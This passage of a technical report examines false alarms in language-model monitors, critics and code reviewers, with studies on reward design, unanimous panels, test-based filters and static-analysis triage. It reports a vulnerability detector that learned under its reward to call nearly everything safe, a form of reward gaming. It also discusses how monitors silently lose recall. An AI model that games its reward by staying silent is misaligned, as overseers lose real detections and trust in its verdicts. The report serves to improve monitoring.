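Conventional statistical models first score every transaction. The compact set includes all 363 legitimate transactions that these models scored as most suspicious, each with a weight of 1, and a sample of 2,139 of the rest, each of which represents about 474 transactions on average.

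Weights greatly change the results. A program that flagged everything would have a precision of 33.3% on the compact set, but only 0.123% on the full data. The seven language models tested did about as badly. Their weighted precision was between 0.94 and 1.03 times the base rate, so a transaction they flagged was about as likely to be illicit as one picked at random. When the prompt contained no worked examples, six of the seven flagged at least 97.8% of the illicit transactions, but only because they flagged nearly everything.

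Weighting has the opposite effect on the conventional models. They flagged 5% of the legitimate transactions, or 127 cases, all from the most suspicious group, which has a weight of 1. In the full data, that is 127 false alarms among more than a million legitimate transactions, a rate of about 0.01%. Their precision is therefore about 85%, even though illicit transactions are so rare. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the models' threshold using the test answers.

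The language models were also at an unfair disadvantage because their prompts showed a network of transactions without marking which one to judge. In 324 of the 3,753 prompts, that transaction was missing entirely. Even when it was included, the models had average false-alarm rates of 61% to 97%, but they still had to guess which transaction to judge. The researchers have released corrected prompts but have no results for them yet. The study is therefore better evidence for the sampling method than for how well language models detect money laundering.

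In tests with conventional models that were not used to choose the sample, the method's estimates of F1 were typically within 2.6 percentage points of the true value, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 points for uniform sampling. But the margins of error that a user could calculate from a single sample were 27 to 55 points wide.

### Reward a correct null verdict

Many monitors now learn by reinforcement, earning a score for each verdict. Let a correct report earn 1, a false report lose c, a correct null verdict earn r, and a miss earn 0. If an input contains a problem with probability p, then on average

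- reporting earns p − (1 − p)c;
- a null verdict earns (1 − p)r.

Reporting pays when the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to

p > (r + c) / (1 + r + c)

If r and c are both 0, the right side is 0, so reporting a problem is the better choice, however unlikely the problem is. A bug-finder has this incentive when it earns points for real bugs and loses none for false ones.

| A false report loses (c) | A correct null verdict earns (r) | Reporting pays when p is above |
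|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 9% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% |

Only the sum r + c affects the threshold, so punishing false reports can have the same effect on it as rewarding correct null verdicts. Reporting has the higher expected reward when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed r + c. If the training data had the natural base rate, the team could therefore set r + c to the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss.

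When problems are more common in training than in deployment, r + c has to be larger. Suppose problems make up half of the training cases but only 1% of deployment cases, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If training matched the deployment base rate, r + c would be 0.1. But the odds of a problem are 99 times higher in training, so r + c should be 9.9. Leaving it at 0.1 would teach the monitor to flag cases that look up to ten times more typical of clean inputs than of problems.

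### Results from trained critics and bug-finders

Several recent projects reward correct null verdicts. *DeepCritic* (2025) trains a small model to check solutions to maths problems. The model gets a reward of 1 for any correct final judgement and 0 otherwise, so r is 1, c is 0, and reporting an error has the higher expected reward when the probability of an error is above 50%. The main score is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on wrong solutions and on correct ones, so a critic that approved every solution or rejected every solution would score zero.

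*ReCrit* scores how a solution changes after criticism. It gives the largest reward for correcting a wrong solution and the largest penalty for making a correct one wrong. It gives a smaller reward when a correct solution stays correct, because the model learns less from that case. This is a reasonable compromise, since too large a reward for leaving solutions alone could teach a critic to do nothing.

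*Critique-RL* (2025) tested three ways of rewarding a critic for the quality of the revised answer, and none taught it to tell correct answers from incorrect ones effectively. Two made the critic less likely to spoil correct answers, but it still fixed few of the wrong ones. The third made it more aggressive, so it also spoiled more correct answers. A critic apparently needs a separate reward for judging whether the original answer is correct.

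Rewarding a monitor for accurate verdicts can also make it flag more. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model judges each step of its own reasoning. Before it was rewarded for accurate critiques, it flagged too few steps as wrong (11%, when about 19% were). The reward raised the share it flagged to 23%, and the F1 score for judging whole answers rose from 34% to 56%.

Pahwa and colleagues provide the clearest results for code. Clean changes made up 30% of their training cases, and they weighted each clean case more heavily so that the two classes counted equally. The reviewer's reward increased with its confidence in the correct verdict, whether "vulnerable" or "clean". They also added a penalty for false alarms, which was adjusted during training to keep the false-alarm rate near 10%.

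They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of clean cases that the reviewer clears. A reviewer that always gave the same verdict would score 50%. On four applications it had never seen, the trained reviewer scored 64.8%. Ordinary training on labelled examples gave 59.3%, and the much larger Claude Opus 4.8, with no change to its weights, scored 60.4%. Recall and the share of clean cases cleared both improved, so the gain didn't come simply from flagging more or fewer cases.

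The reviewer is still far from good enough for unattended use. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it found 53% of the vulnerabilities in the unseen applications. If 1% of changes were vulnerable, about one flag in twenty would be correct. The method also combined several changes, including the use of an attacker that kept adapting, so these results don't show how much the false-alarm penalty contributed.

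### Unanswerable questions in reading tests

Reading-comprehension researchers faced a similar shortage. Every question in SQuAD, a popular test from 2016, came with a short passage that contained the answer. A system could therefore do well by choosing the most likely phrase without checking that the passage answered the question.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which extended the SQuAD dataset with more than 50,000 questions that the passages couldn't answer. People wrote these questions to resemble answerable ones, and each passage had to contain something that looked like an answer, so the questions were in effect hard clean cases.

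A strong system that had an F1 score of 86% on the old test got only 66% on the new one, while people scored about 89%. A program that never answered would have scored 49%, because nearly half of the test questions had no answer. Computer-generated unanswerable questions were much easier, and the best scores on them were about 15 points higher.

The new test required systems to estimate whether a question had an answer, and developers had to choose a threshold for declining to answer. Within about a year, the best systems matched people on the test. This suggests that models can learn to return a null verdict when the data includes enough difficult examples of it. But a short passage is easy to check completely, so the labels took far less work than they would for code or agents' logs.

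### Can a monitor learn to stay silent?

Adding clean data can teach a monitor to flag too little. CodeQwen1.5, for example, flagged almost no vulnerable Python functions after training on mostly clean ones.

But the reward can also teach a monitor to flag too little, even when clean cases are no more common than problems. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on equal numbers of vulnerable and patched functions. In one version, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one, and a flag counted as correct only if it named the right type of vulnerability. The model soon learned to call nearly everything safe.

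The same kind of calculation as before explains this. Let q be the chance that the model names the right type when a function is vulnerable, and suppose that a flag on patched code also loses 1. Reporting is then better than silence, on average, only when the odds of a vulnerability are above 1/q. Before training, the model flagged 138 of 400 vulnerable functions but named the right type for only 16 of the 138, so q was about 0.12 and the model had to be about 90% sure of a vulnerability for a report to be worthwhile. It could rarely be that sure, so silence was the best strategy.

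A reward that also gave credit for locating and explaining the flaw prevented the collapse. The table shows how each version of the model did on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions.

| Model | Both correct | Found the flaw in neither | Reported the flaw in both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7% | 88% | 1% | 4% |
| After learning from examples | 15% | 80% | 2% | 3% |
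| After reinforcement with the better reward | 21% | 69% | 5% | 5% |

Scoring in pairs makes it easy to spot a monitor that flags nothing, because all of its pairs fall in the "neither" column. Here, that column also includes flags that gave the wrong reason. The final stage raised recall from 17% to 26%, but the share of patched functions in which the model reported the old flaw also rose, from 5% to 10%, so each flag was slightly weaker evidence than before.

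Good "no problem" examples can even help a monitor find more problems, as the examples from Sharma and colleagues' rules for harmless content did. A monitor trained to recognize harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without flagging all of it.

To check whether adding clean data has just made a monitor flag less, a team should measure recall at a fixed false-alarm rate before and after adding it. If recall rises, the monitor has become better at distinguishing problems from clean examples. If recall falls, the new data has made the monitor worse, even if it now raises fewer false alarms at its usual threshold. Overall accuracy is no use for this check because, when problems are rare, a monitor that flags nothing scores almost perfectly.

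After deployment, the team can plant known problems in the monitor's traffic and track how many it flags. These problems should be absent from the training data and resemble real ones as closely as possible. Suppose that retraining cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, while recall on the planted problems falls from 80% to 16%. The monitor would seem much better to the people reading the flags, but each flag would be no more informative than before, and the monitor would miss 84% of problems instead of 20%.

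## Can false alarms be cut without new training data?

False alarms can often be cut by more than half without new training data, but most of the available fixes also discard some real findings. A team that can't retrain its monitor can still rewrite the instructions, run the monitor several times, or add a second check that filters its flags. As with retraining, the team has to measure how many real findings it loses along with the false alarms.

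A filter, like a monitor, multiplies the odds that a flag is right by

(share of real findings kept) / (share of false alarms kept)

A filter that discards both at the same rate shortens the list without improving it.

### MagicSchool's evaluators

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, such as lesson planners and chatbots for students. It uses language models to check the tools' answers for faults like factual errors, flattery or ignoring a student in distress. Each evaluator, a model with a written set of rules, looks for one kind of fault. Analysts read the flags later to decide what to change in the product, while a separate system sends teachers urgent alerts.

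*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms came to dominate the analysts' work. Over six months, 2.5 million evaluations produced 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined the failures and did not confirm 94% of them. In one incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy check, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate before concluding that only the measurement had changed.

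For most evaluators, MagicSchool now runs the model three to five times and raises a flag only if every run returns "fail". It puts cases with split verdicts on a lower-priority list. It also chose a model for each check, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 for tone and teaching quality and GPT-5.4 for mathematics and structure.

The third change was to reserve "fail" for clear, material faults. The old flattery rule, for example, could fail an answer with three phrases of praise close together, so it often flagged warm and useful feedback. The new rule fails an answer only if it has at least five such phrases, the praise visibly displaces the teaching, and the problem is obvious on a first careful reading.

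The team tested 21 evaluators on 2,482 AI answers to invented requests. Before the changes, there were more flags than answers because one answer can receive several flags.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that pointed to a real fault | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 49% |

The number of real faults found went up, which a stricter threshold alone would not explain. The team had also toughened the wording of nine evaluators for the failures it most wanted to catch. However, 30 of the 43 real faults were malformed or cut-off answers, which are easy to recognise. Nobody checked all the unflagged answers, so the total number of faults, and therefore recall, is unknown.

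To check whether the new evaluators had become worse at catching failures, the team wrote 570 deliberately blatant ones. The new evaluators caught all of them, while some of the old ones had missed a few. The test also led the team to reject at least one change, a softened version of the student safety rules. Under those rules, an evaluator passed an answer that dealt with a student's academic question but ignored the student's statement that everything was falling apart.

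The results on blatant failures are weak evidence of how well the evaluators would catch subtler ones. The team dropped borderline cases and kept a case only if several language models agreed it was a failure, which makes a perfect score easier to reach. Some evaluators were also tested on very few cases. An evaluator that caught 12 out of 12 could have a true catch rate as low as 73.5% on similar failures.

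Both test sets are synthetic, and the team chose the settings and reported the results using the same 2,482 answers, so performance on new traffic may be worse. Five other evaluators, which check whether an answer followed all its instructions, never reached the target. Their best versions still flagged 2% to 21% of the answers. The instructions differ from one conversation to the next, so a fixed set of rules can't list them. Rohlfs and colleagues now think a separate evaluator for each important instruction would be better.

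### The arithmetic of unanimous panels

A monitor can be run k times on each case and flag the case only if all k runs flag it. If the runs are independent, the false-alarm rate F becomes Fᵏ and the recall R becomes Rᵏ. Before the changes, a single run of a MagicSchool evaluator flagged 7.7% of answers on average, nearly all of them by mistake. The table uses 7.7% as the false-alarm rate and a hypothetical recall of 90%.

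| Runs that must agree | False-alarm rate | Recall | Precision if 1% of cases are problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 90% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 73% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.0003% | 59% | Over 99.9% |

Three runs would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the monitor would miss 27% of problems instead of the 10% it misses with one run. A "no problem" verdict would also become less informative, dividing the odds of a problem by less than four instead of about nine.

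Runs of the same model aren't independent, though, because they tend to make the same mistakes. When MagicSchool ran three of its evaluators three times instead of once, without changing the rules, flags fell by only about 40%. With independent runs, they would have fallen by more than 99%.

Suppose a model always flags 3.6% of clean cases, flags another 8.2% half the time, and never flags the rest. A single run flags 7.7% of clean cases on average. If a case counts as flagged only when three runs all flag it, the rate falls to 4.6%, a 40% reduction. Adding more runs can't bring it below 3.6%.

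Recall also falls less than it would if every problem had the same 90% chance of being caught in each independent run, in which case requiring three runs to agree would lower recall to 73%. If the model instead always catches 85% of problems and catches another 10% half the time, recall falls from 90% to 86%. The added misses are all problems the model was unsure about, so a test made of blatant failures would show no loss.

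Running a monitor several times on the same case helps more if its mistakes vary between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of answers ten times each and gave the same verdict every time on 80% of the pairs. Any mistakes in those verdicts would remain even if all ten runs had to agree.

In a more favourable example, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), language models scanned the same code five times for vulnerabilities. Findings that Snyk's own scanner also reported appeared in all five scans 85% of the time, compared with 14% for other findings. Keeping only the findings that appear in all five scans would therefore remove most of those Snyk's scanner didn't report and keep most of those it did. But Snyk sells that scanner, and some of the findings it didn't report may be real vulnerabilities.

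Requiring every run to agree can also remove most of the real findings. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) tested a two-stage system for finding vulnerabilities. Five known vulnerabilities reached the second stage, where a language model judges each candidate. A typical run reported one of the five, while ten runs together reported four. In that case, accepting a finding from any run would catch more of the vulnerabilities than requiring agreement.

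### Panels of different models

Using different models should make the runs more independent, but the gain may be small. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The models often made the same mistakes. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, k models are worth about

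k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. These were mostly 2024 and 2025 models doing a different task from monitoring, so the exact figures may not carry over.

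Models can also unanimously dismiss a real problem. In one case in *Refute-or-Promote*, the agents all rejected a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because they thought an attack would need a file of at least 174 MB. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the flaw more serious, found a 4.8 KB file that triggered it.

### Testing the reviewer's own fix

A code reviewer's claim is often easy to test by running the code. Jin and Chen had found very high false-alarm rates when models had to explain and fix the code they rejected, and they reduced those rates with a filter based on such tests. The filter runs both the original program and the model's proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

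| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Cancels the flag, because the fix changed nothing |
| Passes | Fails | Cancels the flag, because the fix broke the program |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the flag |
| Fails | Fails | Asks the model again up to twice, then keeps the flag if the case is still unresolved |

The fix is useful even when the tests are thin. If two programs give the same output on many inputs, the reviewer's objection probably made no difference, and the filter can see this without knowing the right output. These are the averages for the five models:

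| Benchmark | False-alarm rate, before and after | Missed bugs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 55%, 16% | 3.7%, 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69%, 29% | 4.4%, 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51%, 24% | 14.5%, 16.5% |

The filter, which cancels a flag when the program passes all its tests, removed many false alarms and few correct flags. It removed the most correct flags on QuixBugs, which has so few tests that a buggy program can pass them all. The filter's MBPP results are less reliable because the supplied tests never ran.

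Farrag tried the same filter on six newer models, with working tests, and the gain was much smaller. The models had flagged supposedly correct Python programs 195 times. The filter cancelled 62 of these flags, lowering the false-alarm rate from 12.5% to 8.6%, but it also wrongly cancelled 11 flags on buggy programs. It did about as well with only the examples in the task description, so a team may not need a full set of tests.

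Many of the flags the filter kept probably pointed to real bugs in the supposedly correct programs. For 82 of these flags, the fix and the original program gave different outputs on some input. Farrag found that the task description supported the fix's output in 57 of these cases and the original's in only two.

### Learning from users' feedback

Programmers who use an AI reviewer accept some of its comments, reject others and ignore many. This feedback is plentiful but unreliable, since a busy programmer may ignore a good comment. In *ConceptRM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to train a second model that blocks poor comments before anyone sees them. The reviewer stays the same, but the filter needs training data, including some new labels.

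The team started with 74,876 comments from a large company, a third of them accepted, a third rejected and a third ignored. They trained six models, each using the accepted comments plus a different share of the ignored ones as examples of good comments. Then they used a small set of comments labelled by experts to choose the combination of models that blocked the most poor comments for each good one lost. They used that combination to relabel all the feedback and trained the final filter on the new labels.

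The method needs 100 to 1,000 expert labels, each decided by a vote of three senior engineers. The table shows results on the company's own comments for the stricter version, which counts a comment as poor only if all the chosen models agree.

| Filter | Poor comments blocked | Good comments lost | Odds that a remaining comment is good, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model, with only a prompt | 31% | 13% | 1.3 |
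| Trained on the raw feedback | 73% | 35% | 2.4 |
| ConceptRM, 100 expert labels | 51% | 16% | 1.7 |
| ConceptRM, 1,000 expert labels | 48% | 13% | 1.7 |

ConceptRM blocked 50% more poor comments than the prompted model while losing the same share of good ones. The filter trained on raw feedback let fewer poor comments through than ConceptRM, but it threw away more than a third of the good ones. Which filter is better depends on how much it matters to lose a good comment. Most of ConceptRM's benefit came from the first 100 labels.

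The filter still lets through about half of the poor comments, and some of those it blocks aren't false alarms, because the experts also counted a comment as poor if it was correct but too trivial to be worth the work.

### Sifting static-analysis warnings at Tencent

Static analysers look for bugs in code without running it. They raise many false alarms because they warn about any path that might lead to an error, including paths the program can never take. At the Chinese technology company Tencent, developers spend 10 to 20 minutes checking each warning.

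Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested whether language models could do this checking. The 433 warnings they used came from Tencent's advertising software; 105 were real bugs and 328 were false alarms. The best method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold for the error to occur. A language model then checks whether they can all hold at once.

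| Method | Model | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | GPT-4o | 45% | 66% | 1.2 |
| Plain prompt | Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 83% | 1.1 |
| LLM4PFA | GPT-4o | 98% | 75% | About 40 |
| LLM4PFA | Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 88% | About 15 |

The models were nearly useless with a plain prompt. With LLM4PFA, four models removed 94% to 98% of false alarms but also discarded 12% to 25% of the real bugs. Du and colleagues call this recall high but acknowledge that it is below the 90% companies expect. They suggest replacing one of Tencent's two rounds of human review with the method.

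Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed bug would do. Du and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Tencent's warnings are false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 warnings are real. With Claude Opus 4, the filter would pass on 88 real bugs and 54 false alarms, saving 858 checks but missing 12 bugs. That is about 72 checks, or 12 to 24 hours of work, saved per missed bug. The time saved would easily justify missing a minor crash in an advertising system, but would come nowhere near justifying a missed flaw that lets attackers in.

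Accuracy alone would not have shown this loss. LineVul, the older vulnerability classifier, labeled 76% of the warnings correctly because it called every one a false alarm, so it removed all the real bugs along with the false alarms.

### Leaving the decision to a proof

A filter can avoid most of this loss if it discards a warning only when a program has shown that the error can't happen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes EVIDENT, a system that does this for the Linux kernel. A language model writes a small program that sets up the relevant part of the kernel. A precise static analyser then considers every value the inputs could take. EVIDENT discards the warning only if the analyser rules out the error and further checks find no sign that the setup has hidden it.

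On 200 warnings, EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 removed 102 of 160 false alarms and kept all 40 real bugs. Systems that let GPT-5.5 make the final decision removed more false alarms but discarded 11 to 18 of the real bugs. Real bugs can be discarded because the code looks safe. In one case, the code checks that a number is at most 16 before using it, but a large negative number passes the check and then turns positive when the program stores it in a smaller format.

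EVIDENT multiplies the odds that a warning is real by only about 2.8, far less than Tencent's best method. Because the test included only 40 real bugs, the true share of real bugs it discards could be as high as 7%. It suits cases where missing a real problem would be very harmful and the warning makes a claim precise enough to analyse. No such analyser exists for most misuse of chatbots.

### When does a monitor need better data?

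The right fix depends on why the monitor raises false alarms, and rerunning it on a hundred of them can help a team find out. If many disappear on the second run, a unanimous panel will help. If they persist, the team should read the monitor's reasons. A rule that is too broad, like MagicSchool's old flattery rule, is quick to rewrite. Rohlfs and colleagues think such rewriting improved precision more than the panels did. One evaluator, which checks reading level, went from flagging 11% of answers to none with a single run rather than a panel. If the monitor claims that code crashes or gives a wrong output, a test can often show whether the claim is true.

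These fixes won't much help a monitor that can't distinguish problems from similar harmless cases and has no outside check. Rajan's detector flagged repaired code as often as vulnerable code, so stricter rules or more runs would probably remove correct flags along with false alarms. It needs a better model or training data that includes harmless examples that are easily mistaken for problems. Testing a fix on matched pairs of vulnerable and repaired code would reveal this limitation, because the flag rate would fall equally for both.

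A team that can do without new training data still needs checked test data, with both subtle and blatant problems. It should also audit a random sample of the flags the filter discards, much as OpenAI forwards some unflagged activity. This takes far less work than auditing everything the monitor cleared, because real problems are much more common among discarded flags. In the Tencent example, 12 of the 858 discarded warnings are real, so a sample of 300 would contain about four real ones.

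The team should repeat these tests whenever it softens a rule or a vendor changes the model. Softer rules can pile up, like the exceptions in SigmaHQ's collection, even if each was reasonable when someone added it. The team would easily notice a sudden rise in false alarms, like the one MagicSchool had after its vendor's upgrade, but it could overlook an upgrade that makes the monitor miss more problems, because the only sign would be a shorter list of flags.
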